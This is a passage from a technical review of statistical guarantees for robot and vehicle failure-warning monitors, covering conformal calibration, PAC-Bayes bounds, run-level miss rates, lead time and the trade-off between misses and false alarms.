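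When a team wants to know the miss rate precisely instead of keeping it below a limit, the number of calibration cases it needs grows quadratically as the margin of error shrinks. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculates how many cases put the long-run error rate close to a 5% target with 95% probability. It takes 29 cases to get within 5 percentage points, 1,806 to get within 1 point and 7,278 to get within half a point. Halving the margin from 1 point to half a point therefore takes about four times as many cases.

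With only 59 failures, a team also gets more false alarms, because it has to set the threshold at the highest failure score, which brings the average miss rate down to 1.7%. A team with 599 failures could leave about 20 of them above the threshold and still be 95% confident of missing at most 5% of failures. Its average miss rate would be about 3.5%, and it would get fewer false alarms.

### Rain and sunshine separately

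No number of recorded failures gives a useful guarantee for every exact situation. A particular arrangement of cars, speeds and weather practically never occurs twice, so the recordings contain no other failures from it. Suppose a method has to keep its error within 5% in each such situation without assumptions about the data. Vovk proves, building on a lemma by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, that the method must then include every possible label with at least 95% probability in practically every situation. A warning system with this guarantee would therefore sound its alarm at least 95% of the time in practically every situation, whether or not the car is in danger.

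The marginal guarantee does limit the share of failures that occur in situations with high miss rates. If the miss rate averages 5%, situations with a miss rate of 25% or more can account for at most 5/25, or 20%, of failures. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) derives this kind of limit from Markov's inequality, with no assumptions about the distribution. The rainy failures in the example above reach the limit, since they are 20% of all failures and the alarm misses 25% of them. The limit therefore can't be improved without knowing more about the data, and it gives little reassurance about driving in the rain.

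Broad categories are more practical. A team can calibrate separately on failures in rain and in sunshine, just as Luo and colleagues calibrate separately on unsafe and safe cases. Each category then needs its own 19 failures for a marginal guarantee of 5%. Splitting by rain, darkness and road type, with two options each, creates eight categories, which together need at least 152 failures. Vovk advises against letting a typical category shrink below about 100 cases, which would raise the total to about 800.

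With 59 failures in each of two categories, each limit holds with 95% confidence, but the confidence that both hold is only about 90%. Calafiore's rule for combining such certificates is to add up their chances of being wrong. To have 95% confidence in both limits at once, a team can allow each a 2.5% chance of being wrong, which takes 72 failures per category.

Luo and colleagues mention future work on a guarantee that holds whether or not it is raining, and say it would have to be sample-efficient to be useful in robotics.

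### Misses that come together

Luo and colleagues point out that the conformal guarantee suits an individual driver better than a company with a large fleet. Most drivers never face more than one collision, so a driver cares about the chance that the alarm misses that one. The company also cares whether many alarms fail together, and the guarantee doesn't rule this out because it only bounds the chance of missing each failure individually.

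Shared conditions are one reason unflagged failures can cluster. Suppose the forecaster doesn't work at all in fog, which occurs one day in twenty, but works perfectly on all other days. Over a long period, each driver's one dangerous moment has a 5% chance of going unflagged, but on a foggy day the company's alarms miss every failure in the fleet.

Marques shows that a calibrated predictor's errors are dependent even when the cases are independent, because all the predictions use the same threshold. With 19 recorded failures and the threshold at the highest score, the chance of missing the first new failure is 1/20, or 5%. If the alarm does miss it, the threshold is probably too low, and the chance of missing the next one rises to 2/21, or 9.5%. After two misses in a row, it is 3/22, or 13.6%. If a company's 1,000 cars each meet one dangerous situation, it should expect 50 misses on average,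 but about one calibration in seven will set a threshold that leads to more than 100 expected misses.

Luo and colleagues describe correlated misses as an unavoidable result of correlated data, and suggest insurance as one way to manage the risk. That description is fair for correlation caused by fog. The correlation caused by the shared threshold is avoidable, because it shrinks as the team records more failures. With 999 recorded failures, one miss raises the chance of the next only from 5.0% to 5.1%.

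### What the reshuffled driving data can reveal

Luo and colleagues say their experiments give strong evidence that simultaneous misses do not occur in practice. Over 100 random splits of the Lyft driving data, the variance of the measured miss rate stays below 0.003 at every setting, from which they conclude that the miss rates cluster around ε. But variance is in squared units, so the number to compare with ε is its square root, the standard deviation.

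| ε | Reported variance | Standard deviation, percentage points | Standard deviation expected for independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00096 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 4% | 0.0019 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 6% | 0.0014 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 8% | 0.0023 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 0.0024 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

The standard deviation is one and a half times the target at ε = 2% and still more than half the target at 6%. With spreads this large, a fleet operator could not conclude that the miss rate stays near its target.

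They are also about what independent failures would give. The last column assumes about 50 failures on each side of the split and an average miss rate of ε. It uses Marques's result that the number of errors in a batch follows a beta-binomial distribution, in which the true error rate is drawn from a beta distribution and each case then goes wrong independently at that rate. Part of the spread comes from the small test set, where one miss changes the measured rate by 2 percentage points. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) also notes that a small test set widens the spread of measured results beyond that of the beta distribution.

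The table shows no sign of extra correlation, but the test couldn't have found any. If the cases are exchangeable, Marques's distribution depends only on the numbers of calibration and test cases and the threshold's rank, and shuffling makes them exchangeable. If all the badly forecast failures in the pool had come from one foggy afternoon, shuffling would have scattered them over both sides of the split, and the variance would have been the same. Luo and colleagues had also removed any correlation within scenes by taking only one trajectory from each.

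*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends comparing results from many data splits with the theoretical distribution to catch programming errors. To look for correlated misses, an engineer would instead have to keep the data from each drive or day together, count the misses in each, and check whether they cluster more than the beta-binomial distribution allows.

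### Failure predictors with PAC-Bayes bounds

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, object to conformal calibration because a team usually has only one dataset, and the alarm it gets from that dataset may miss more failures than the limit allows. In a simulated example with a 5% target, the average miss rate was within the target but many individual alarms missed more than 5% of failures, which agrees with the calculation above. With a single threshold, a team can easily reduce the share of such alarms by using the highest of 59 failure scores, although Farid and colleagues describe this reduction as difficult in conformal prediction.

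Their alternative trains a neural network to predict failures and bounds its error using the same data. It relies on PAC-Bayes theory, which deals with a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. The engineer fixes one distribution, the prior, without using the data that will support the bound. Training on those data then turns it into another, the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the N training environments, the posterior's true error is at most

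observed error + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the posterior from the prior. The idea is that networks which have moved only a little can't have memorized much of the data, so their observed error is a good guide. The images within a run are correlated, but Farid and colleagues count each whole run in a new environment as one data point, and the environments are independent.

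The error in this formula is the share of all runs in which the predictor is wrong, so a predictor that never predicts a failure can do well when failures are rare. In a small example from Farid and colleagues, the robot fails 12.5% of the time, and the predictor with the fewest errors never predicts a failure.

They therefore derive a class-conditional bound on

(1 − λ) × miss rate + λ × false-alarm rate,

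where setting λ to 0 leaves only the miss rate and setting it to 1 leaves only the false-alarm rate. A miss rate has the share of failures in its denominator, and this share is itself uncertain. Farid and colleagues replace it with a lower limit that holds with high probability, and then use a union bound, which adds up the chances that any of the steps fails.

The bound requires more runs when failures are rarer. For the miss rate, the square-root term is divided by the lower limit on the share of failures. If failures become half as common, a team needs about four times as many runs to keep this term the same size, and those runs contain twice as many failures. Farid and colleagues write that a fixed number of failures is enough for a given confidence, but this doesn't seem to follow from this part of their formula. They do say that a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time may require a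 very large number of training runs.

They tested the method on a small drone that flies between obstacles and on a robot arm that picks up mugs. The drone's predictor uses the four most recent depth images and has to predict a crash half a second ahead, the time the drone needs to stop. In one setting, they placed some obstacles behind others so that the drone couldn't see them at first. For the arm, they used three versions of the grasping policy, saved at different stages of its training. A grasp counted as a failure if the arm didn't lift the mug or pressed on it too hard. For each drone setting, they used 10,000 simulated environments to train the prior and another 10,000 for the posterior and the bound. For the arm, each of these two sets had 5,000 environments.

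| Task | Runs that fail, simulated | Guaranteed limit on total error | Total error, simulated | Errors on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, standard obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Mugs, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Mugs, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Mugs, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

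The limits are within about 3 percentage points of the simulated errors, which is tight for a bound on a neural network. The real robots did about as well as the simulated ones. The drone's predictor missed no crash in 30 flights, and the arm's predictors missed two failures in 90 attempts. The middle grasping policy was slightly above its limit, at 13.3%. Farid and colleagues suggest that the small number of trials or differences between real and simulated camera images may explain this. The guarantee covers new environments from the simulator and doesn't formally extend to the real robots.

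The limits in the table apply to total error, so they constrain misses only weakly. With the best grasping policy, 12.4% of runs fail and the limit on total error is 8.7%. A predictor that missed 70% of the failures and never raised a false alarm would meet that limit. The class-conditional bounds, which limit the miss and false-alarm rates separately, are the relevant ones for a warning system. Farid and colleagues plot them for the drone and the middle grasping policy over a range of weights on misses, and the measured rates follow them closely. On the real drone with hidden obstacles, the predictor caught all nine crashes, but with so few crashes the true miss rate could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

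The two approaches need very different amounts of data. The PAC-Bayes bound for the drone with standard obstacles rests on 10,000 environments, and the drone would crash in about 2,500 of them. A team that already had a trained predictor could use 59 of those crashes to set its threshold and have 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%. This would not bound the false-alarm rate, whereas the PAC-Bayes method can bound both rates.

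## From single moments to whole runs, and warning in time

Luo and colleagues' guarantee covers one decision about one situation. A deployed monitor makes many such decisions in a run, often several per second, each using nearly the same sensor readings as the one before. A team therefore needs a further argument to bound how often a whole run will fail without an alarm, or how often an alarm will interrupt a safe run.

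### Many checks in one run

Suppose a monitor checks a robot 100 times during a run, and a run counts as a miss only if it fails and no check raised an alarm. Extra checks can then lower the miss rate but never raise it, because a new check can't cancel another check's alarm. But in a safe run, each check is another chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 1% per check and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

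Correlation between checks usually makes this figure smaller. If all 100 checks in a run always gave the same answer, the chance of a false alarm during the run would still be 1%. If the run had ten independent stretches, with the same answer throughout each, it would be 9.6%. Nobody knows in advance how strong the correlation is, so the false-alarm rate for runs has to be measured on whole runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* calibrates on full runs for this reason, and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version that uses the highest score in each successful run.

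In runs with 100 independent checks, an alarm that goes off at random in only 3% of checks will catch 95% of failures, but it will also interrupt 95% of safe runs.

If an alarm is reliable at one particular moment in each failed run, the other checks can't raise the miss rate, no matter how the checks are correlated.

### An alarm built from stopped runs

Feldman and colleagues use the moment at which a person would stop the run. Their system works as follows:

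1. A person watches the robot's runs, usually in simulation, and stops each one that turns unsafe. Runs that reach their goal or run out of time count as safe.
2. The system stores the last state of each stopped run. A state can be a position, orientation and velocity, or a set of features computed from a camera image. Call the number of stored states N.
3. For each stored state, the system computes the distance to the nearest other stored state. It sorts these N distances and takes the k-th smallest as a radius r, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ and ε is the target miss rate.
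4. In service, it raises the alarm whenever the current state is within r of a stored state.

In an invented example, a robot drives along a corridor, and an observer has stopped five runs at 2.0, 2.3, 3.1, 7.0 and 7.4 metres from the start. The distances to the nearest other stop are 0.3, 0.3, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 metres. For a target miss rate of one in three, k is 4, so r is the fourth-smallest of these distances, 0.4 metres, and the alarm covers the stretches from 1.6 to 3.5 metres and from 6.6 to 7.8 metres. For a target of one in six, k is 5, so r is 0.8 metres, the distance for the isolated stop at 3.1 metres. This widens the alarm zone around all five stops, and the stretches now run from 1.2 to 3.9 metres and from 6.2 to 8.2 metres.

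As with the plain rule, k can't be larger than N, so the smallest enforceable miss rate is 1/(N + 1), or one in six with five failures.

The theorem behind step 3 assumes that the stored states are independent draws from the failure distribution and that the next failure comes from the same distribution. Under these assumptions, the next failure state lies within r of a stored one with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for any failure distribution and, as with other surrogate scores, any measure of distance.

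### Why no failures need to be held back

Calibration normally requires failures that were not used to build the score. Here the system uses the same stored states to build the score and to calibrate it. This seems to break the equal-ranks argument, because the system compares a new state with N stored states but compared each stored state with only N − 1 others.

We can repair the argument by adding the new failure state x to the N stored ones and computing the same kind of distance for all N + 1. Let sᵢ be the distance from stored state i to the nearest of the other N states, including x, and let s₍new₎ be the distance from x to the nearest stored state. These N + 1 distances are exchangeable, so s₍new₎ is at most the k-th smallest of the sᵢ with probability at least k/(N + 1).

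This would be a valid alarm rule, but an expensive one, because every sᵢ depends on x and the system would have to recompute them at each check. Feldman and colleagues avoid this with a short observation. If αᵢ is the distance from stored state i to the nearest other stored state, then

sᵢ = min(αᵢ, distance from x to state i) ≤ αᵢ.

Using the αᵢ instead of the sᵢ can therefore only raise the k-th smallest value, which can only add alarms. The αᵢ don't depend on x, so the system computes the radius once, before the robot starts.

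The substitution makes the alarm only slightly more conservative. When distances are symmetric and have no ties, the average miss rate at the failure state is at least ε − 2/(N + 1). With 25 failures and a 20% target, it is between 12.3% and 20%. Feldman and colleagues checked these limits by fitting the alarm to artificial data 1,000 times, using 30 failures each time. The average miss rate fell between the limits, and the rates for individual fits varied around it, as expected from a marginal guarantee.

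A second version also uses states from safe runs. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest stored failure minus the squared distance to the nearest recorded safe state, so the alarm zone shrinks where the robot has often passed safely. Once the safe states are fixed, this difference is a measure of dissimilarity. The theorem still applies because it allows any such measure, even one that gives a different value from A to B than from B to A.

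### From the last state to the whole run

The theorem concerns one state, and a short proof extends it to the run. A run stops as soon as it becomes unsafe, so the last state of a failed run is its failure state. A run with no alarm at any state had, in particular, no alarm at its last state. Therefore

Pr[no alarm in the run | the run fails] ≤ Pr[no alarm at the last state | the run fails] ≤ ε.

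The proof allows any correlation between states within a run, because each failed run contributes only one state to the calibration. The runs must be independent of each other.

If a share β of all runs fail, then at most a share εβ of all runs fail without an alarm. A team can use this bound to choose ε. For example, if a robot fails in 10% of runs and the team can accept unflagged failures in 1% of all runs, it needs ε = 10%, for which nine recorded failures are enough.

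### Two quadcopter tests

In the first test, a simulated quadcopter started at a random point near the edge of a room and had to reach the centre. Its controller had no information about four obstacles in the way, and 52% of runs ended in a collision. Here a collision ended the run, so no human judgement was needed. The quadcopter's state consisted of nine numbers giving its position, orientation and velocity.

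With 25 recorded collisions and a 20% target, the warning system prevented every collision in 50 new runs, where the bound would have allowed about five. Feldman and colleagues then repeated the calibration 20 times, each time with 25 new failures, and tested the alarms on 500 runs. The average share of runs that collided without an alarm was at most εβ at every target between 1/26 and 25/26.

The alarm that uses both failures and safe states raised fewer false alarms than two simpler ones, and all three met the bound on misses. An alarm based only on distance from recorded safe states did badly because many new runs started far from any recorded safe run.

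Feldman and colleagues also tried standard classifiers on the same data. These needed separate failures for calibration, so the team trained them on 15 failures and calibrated on the other 10. Ten failures can't support a miss rate below 1/11, or 9.1%, whereas the nearest-neighbour alarm can use all 25 and reach 1/26, or 3.8%. At the same target, the nearest-neighbour alarm had fewer false alarms than a neural network or a support vector machine, and about as many as a random forest that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe cases.

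The second test used a neural network that steers a quadcopter through a gate from camera images, in a photorealistic simulator built from pictures of a real room. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated runs and stopped 45 in which the quadcopter seemed unlikely to get through. For each of 20 random splits, the researchers fitted the alarm to 30 of the stopped runs and 100 safe ones and tested it on the rest.

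Raw images make poor states for measuring distance, so each image was reduced to 400 numbers in four different ways. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that keeps the directions in which the images vary most, and a nonlinear variant of it gave fewer false alarms than a neural network trained on the safe runs and CLIP, a large pretrained image model. The average miss rate was within the target for all four. A check took between 0.4 and 24 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run many times a second.

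The gate results are less precise than those of the first test. Each split left only 15 stopped runs for testing, so one miss changed the measured rate by almost 7 percentage points. The labels also came from one person, who stopped runs before the quadcopter reached the gate. A miss means the alarm did not go off where that person would have intervened, and some of the stopped runs might have recovered.

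### A fallback when perception fails

An alarm only helps if the robot or its operator can do something safe in response. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) connect the alarm to a fallback controller. A neural network estimates part of the robot's state, such as its position, from camera images. A *perception fault* is an estimate whose error exceeds a fixed tolerance. The monitor can't measure this error while the robot is operating, so it uses an anomaly score that tends to be high for images unlike the network's training images.

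The controller is a form of model predictive control (MPC), which makes a new short-term plan at every step and carries out only the first action. It makes two plans with the same first action. One is for the task, and the other is a fallback that brings the robot to a safe condition using only measurements that don't depend on the network. When the alarm goes off, the robot follows the fallback plan from the previous step, which the controller made while the estimate was still good.

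For a delivery drone, the safe condition might be resting on the ground anywhere except on a road. In one simulation, the controller slowed the drone at the edge of a road until it found a way across that always kept a landing place within reach. A simpler controller looked for a fallback only after the camera failed, and the drone landed on the road.

The proof of safety requires an alarm no later than the first perception fault. The original Algorithm 1 guarantees this only for a single query, so Sinha and colleagues changed which cases it calibrates on:

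1. Record N runs in which the true state is known, and find the first perception fault in each.
2. Discard the runs without a fault. Keep the anomaly score at the first fault of each remaining run, and call the number of these scores M.
3. At every step in service, apply Algorithm 1 to the current score and these M scores, with δ in place of ε and with higher scores counting as less safe. Trigger the fallback if the alarm goes off.

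The important change is in step 1, which takes one moment from each run.

The guarantee assumes that the recorded runs are independent and come from one distribution. It also assumes that the measurements the fallback uses, such as speed, are always accurate, and that there is a set of safe states in which the robot can remain using those measurements alone. The controller must be able to find a fallback plan at the start, and the alarm must be silent at the first step. The guarantee holds however bad the anomaly score is.

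Under these assumptions, the miss rate is at most

δ + 1/(M + 1) + TV,

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The two distributions describe the robot's state, estimate and anomaly score at the first fault, in the recorded runs and in service. To keep them the same, Sinha and colleagues record the calibration runs with the same controller and in the same mix of environments, and trigger the fallback from the true error instead of the alarm.

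They state that TV is then zero, but this doesn't follow. Their definition for service includes only runs that reach the first fault without an earlier alarm. Runs with high anomaly scores tend to set off the alarm early and drop out, so the remaining runs have unusually low scores. The end result still holds because Feldman and colleagues' proof for whole runs also works here. Until its first alarm, a run in service is no different from a recorded one. An alarm that stays silent up to and including the first fault is silent at that fault, which happens in at most a share δ + 1/(M + 1) of the runs that would have had a fault.

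Sinha and colleagues tested the system on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A fault was an error of more than 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 metres in distance, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. On average, visibility worsened in a third of the runs, after 13 to 19 seconds, because of darkness, rain, snow or camera problems such as blur.

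They recorded 100 runs for calibration, which would give about 30 faults at most, and tested on 900 more. The miss rate was within the bound at every setting. At a 5% target, the false-alarm rate was close to zero, which is a strong result for so few calibration faults. At a 10% target, the aircraft never left the runway. Without braking, it would have done so in more than 80% of the runs in which it braked. The remaining stops, up to a fifth, were unnecessary for safety. Most of these don't appear in the false-alarm rate, which counts only stops in runs without any perception fault. The system can't return to normal operation after a stop, so each unnecessary stop ends the task.

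### An alarm at the last instant

In the theorem of Feldman and colleagues, an alarm at the final state counts as a success. If the failure is a collision, that alarm sounds as the quadcopter hits the obstacle. An alarm may well sound earlier, but the theorem doesn't require it. For the aircraft, an alarm at the first fault is early enough, because the failure is a bad estimate and a fallback plan is ready. The driver alert gains time from its forecast, but its guarantee doesn't include a minimum warning time.

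*Lead time* is the time between the first alarm and the failure, so it depends on when one considers the failure to have begun. In *FailureSpot* (2026), annotators went through runs frame by frame and marked where the robot first clearly deviated from its task, for example by missing an object or getting stuck. They also marked the moment of any recovery. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than a marked failure time, and bounds the miss rate under this stricter rule.

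A detector can score well on average lead time, as on miss rate, by flagging every run immediately. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) measures how soon detectors flag failed runs and points out this weakness in the measure.

### Marking an earlier state

A team can build lead time into the guarantee by storing states from before the failure. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the observer stop runs when a collision seems imminent, or that the team go back after a failure and mark a state several steps earlier.

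Suppose the team stores the state one second before each failure. A new run with no alarm up to one second before its failure had no alarm at that moment, so the proof for whole runs still applies. At most a share ε of failures will then lack an alarm at least one second ahead. A first alarm in the last second counts as a miss. The guarantee doesn't cover runs that fail within their first second, because they have no state to store.

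Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, did this for test pilots, who fly demanding maneuvers in aircraft whose exact behavior is not yet known. They simulated pushing the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second, with randomly drawn aircraft properties. A run failed if the sideways acceleration reached half the acceleration of gravity. For each of 50 failed runs, they stored the data the monitor would have had a quarter of a second before the failure.

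A quarter of a second's warning would leave a pilot almost no time to move the controls, because people take roughly that long to react to a simple signal. Farid and colleagues' drone needed half a second to stop. A practical system would therefore need to mark states earlier.

### What lead time costs

States well before a failure are harder to tell apart from safe ones than states just before it. A quadcopter about to touch a pillar is easy to recognize, but one that is two metres away and flying towards it may be about to turn. To catch the same share of failures this early, the alarm has to go off in more safe states too.

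The driver alert shows how quickly false alarms can increase with lead time. Suppose the closest gap is 4 metres in every dangerous encounter and 12 metres in every harmless one. The system forecasts this gap once per encounter, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 2 metres for each second of lead time. To miss only 5% of dangerous encounters, the system must set its threshold 1.645 standard deviations above 4 metres.

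| Lead time | Standard deviation of forecast | Alarm threshold | False-alarm rate per harmless encounter | Drives with a false alarm, 20 harmless encounters each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1 m | 5.6 m | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 second | 2 m | 7.3 m | 0.9% | 17% |
| 1.5 seconds | 3 m | 8.9 m | 15% | 96% |
| 2 seconds | 4 m | 10.6 m | 36% | almost 100% |

The miss rate is 5% in every row. Going from 1 second to 1.5 seconds of warning raises the false-alarm rate per encounter from 0.9% to 15%. Because each drive has many encounters, nearly every drive would then include a false alarm. If the team accepted a miss rate of 20% at 1.5 seconds, the false-alarm rate would fall to 3.4% per encounter, but half of all drives would still include a false alarm.

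Better forecasts reduce false alarms, as the flight-test experiments show. The monitor used three successive readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, and compared this prediction with predictions from recorded safe and failed runs. Feldman, Harp and colleagues fitted it to ten separate sets of 50 failed runs and tested it on 500 runs. They counted a miss when the monitor had raised no alarm by a quarter of a second before failure, and the average miss rate stayed within the target. The monitor raised more false alarms when it compared the readings directly, without the prediction.

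A simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration, gave fewer false alarms than any other score, including the current sideways acceleration. It works because the safety limit in this experiment is a limit on sideways acceleration. When safety depends on a pilot's judgement or a slow structural calculation, such a score may not be available.

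## False alarms and what they cost

In the flight-test experiments, a better score reduced false alarms without changing the limit on misses. Once a team has fixed the miss rate, the false-alarm rate depends on how much the scores of safe cases overlap with those of failures and on how many failures the team has recorded.

### Overlapping scores

A team with unlimited recordings could set its threshold at exactly the score that 5% of failures exceed. Its false-alarm rate would then be the share of safe cases that score at or below this threshold. That share is zero if every safe case scores higher than every failure, and 95% if safe and failing cases have the same distribution of scores. Luo and colleagues expect most real systems to fall in between. More recordings can't bring the false-alarm rate below this share, so a team that wants fewer false alarms has to find a better score or accept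 more misses.

Luo and colleagues' grasping experiment shows how much the alarm depends on the score. The score came from GQ-CNN (Grasp Quality Convolutional Neural Network), which takes a 3D point cloud of an object and a proposed grasp, and outputs the probability that the robot will pick the object up and carry it. They tested it on DexNet 4.0, a dataset of simulated objects and a two-fingered gripper, using attempts the network had not trained on. They calibrated the alarm on a random half of these attempts, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 100 times.

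Lowering ε from 10% to 5% halved the share of failed grasps that the alarm missed, from 10% to 5%, but nearly tripled the share of successful grasps that set it off, from 4% to 11%.

The researchers then made the score worse on purpose by mixing in random noise. They gave the noise a weight of a quarter, then a half, and finally used noise alone. The miss rate stayed within its bound, but the false-alarm rate rose at every step, reaching 90% to 95% with pure noise.

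### Too few recorded failures

A team with few recordings doesn't know exactly which score 5% of failures exceed, and this uncertainty leads to more false alarms. The next table shows the effect with invented scores. Scores for safe and failing cases are normally distributed with the same spread, and the average safe case scores three standard deviations higher than the average failure. An overlap of about this size would produce the results of the grasping experiment.

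| Recorded failures | Threshold | Average miss rate | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | highest failure score | 5.0% | 15% |
| 59 | third highest | 5.0% | 11% |
| unlimited | score that 5% of failures exceed | 5.0% | 9% |
| 59 | highest | 1.7% | 26% |

The first 40 extra failures bring the false-alarm rate most of the way down to its floor of 9%, and further recordings reduce it little. The last row shows that the calibration-conditional guarantee more than doubles the false alarms for a team with 59 recorded failures.

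With fewer than 19 failures and a 5% target, the situation is much worse. Luo and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that a warning system with T recorded failures and a miss rate of at most ε has a false-alarm rate of at least

1 − (T + 1)ε,

provided that it decides by rank, meaning that it uses only the order of the scores and not their values. For a 5% target, this gives:

| Recorded failures | Lowest possible false-alarm rate |
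|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 14 | 25% |
| 19 | 0% |

The proof covers a rule that uses the score's rank with probability γ and otherwise raises the alarm regardless of the score. Unless the rule always raises the alarm, it can stay silent for at least one rank. A new failure has that rank with probability 1/(T + 1), so the miss rate is at least γ/(T + 1). To keep the miss rate within ε, γ can be at most (T + 1)ε. The rule raises the alarm regardless of the score in a share 1 − γ of safe cases, so its false-alarm rate is at least 1 − γ, which is at least 1 − (T + 1)ε.

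With nine failures, a team can reach the limit of 50% if its score separates safe and failing cases perfectly. The team stays silent only if the new score is higher than all nine recorded scores and a coin toss comes up heads. Otherwise, it raises the alarm. A new failure scores higher than all nine with probability 1/10, so the miss rate is 1/20, or 5%. Every safe case scores higher than all nine, so half of them set off the alarm. Neither Algorithm 1 nor the plain rule uses a coin toss, so with nine failures both would always raise the alarm.

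Luo and colleagues prove the limit only for rules that use ranks, and conjecture that it holds for all rules. The conjecture is right for any rule whose bound on misses relies on exchangeability alone. If the scores of T failures and one safe case are put in random order, the resulting sequence is exchangeable, so a rule that works for every exchangeable sequence must stay silent on the last score with probability at most ε. The last score is the safe one with probability 1/(T + 1). The rule then has T recorded failures and a new safe case, just as it would in service, so it stays silent with probability 1 minus the false-alarm rate. This probability divided by T + 1 can't be larger than ε, which gives the same limit.

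A team can get below the limit by assuming more about its data. If failure scores are normally distributed, setting the threshold 1.96 sample standard deviations above the mean of just nine scores gives an average miss rate of 5%. The false-alarm rate can then be far below 50%. But the bound on misses depends on the shape of the distribution, and nine scores are too few to check whether the highest failure scores follow a normal curve.

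This limit comes only from the number of recorded failures, T. It falls to zero once T + 1 reaches 1/ε, and the number of false alarms then depends on how much the scores overlap. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of recorded failures in a test on the nuScenes driving data. With few failures, the target and the false-alarm rate could not both be low. When they lowered the target in proportion to 1/T as they added failures, the false-alarm rate stayed low and fairly steady.

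### How many alarms are real

The effect of an 11% false-alarm rate depends on how common failures are. Suppose 1% of situations end in failure and the alarm misses 5% of these. Out of 10,000 situations, 100 are failures, and the alarm catches 95 of them. The other 9,900 are safe, but the alarm goes off in 11% of them, which adds 1,089 false alarms.

| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
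|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 11% | 95 | 1,089 | 8% |
| 95% | 95 | 9,405 | 1% |

In general, if a share π of situations are failures, m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f).

This is Bayes' rule, and Podolinsky and colleagues use a version of it to tell operators what an alarm means. When failures are rare and the system catches nearly all of them, about half of the alarms are real if the false-alarm rate f is about equal to the failure rate π. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 situations, the false-alarm rate therefore has to be about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real.

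As a robot improves, a smaller share of its alarms are correct if the warning system's miss and false-alarm rates stay the same. With a 1% false-alarm rate, for example, better training that reduces the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the share of correct alarms from about half to about 9%, while the bound on misses stays the same.

### Choosing between misses and false alarms

Luo and colleagues treat false alarms as less important than misses because an unnecessary warning "might only be an inconvenience", while a miss can be catastrophic. That ranking is reasonable for a single warning, but a team setting ε has to compare many false alarms with a few misses.

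In the grasping results, lowering ε from 10% to 5% prevented 5 misses in every 100 failures and added 7 false alarms in every 100 safe cases. If 1% of grasps fail, that means 5 fewer misses and 693 more false alarms in 10,000 grasps, or about 139 extra false alarms for each miss prevented. The lower ε is then worthwhile only if a miss does more than 139 times as much harm as a false alarm. If half of grasps fail, the ratio is 1.4, and the lower ε is almost certainly the better choice.

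The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds. A warehouse robot that gets an alarm before it closes its gripper may only need to try another grasp, whereas a failed grasp can damage goods or stop the line. In Sinha and colleagues' simulation, an aircraft brakes to a stop after an alarm and can't resume its task. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* contrasts surgery and shared assembly work, where an early warning may justify more false alarms, with logistics, where a misplaced parcel is often harmless and a person has to check every false alarm.

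When the alarm goes to a person, false alarms can also cause real failures to go unanswered, because people tend to respond more slowly, or not at all, to an alarm that is usually wrong. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. The guarantee on misses only covers whether the alarm goes off. If the alarm catches 95% of dangerous situations and a driver responds to 60% of warnings, he responds to only 57% of the dangerous situations, and the effective miss rate is 43% instead of 5%. Lowering ε could then make the driver less safe if the additional false alarms make him ignore more of the real ones.

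The driver-alert experiment can't show how large this effect is, because Luo and colleagues used recorded drives in which no driver heard a warning. They leave the effect of warnings on behavior to future work. A team that sends alarms to people would have to measure how often those people respond at the false-alarm rate they will experience in use.

### Detectors calibrated on successful runs

Most recent detectors for robots with learned controllers limit false alarms instead of misses, mainly because examples of failure are scarce, while successful runs are usually plentiful. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* points out that producing failures on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that robots in complex environments can fail in too many ways for a team to record them all. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*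 adds that labelled failures are costly to collect on real robots.

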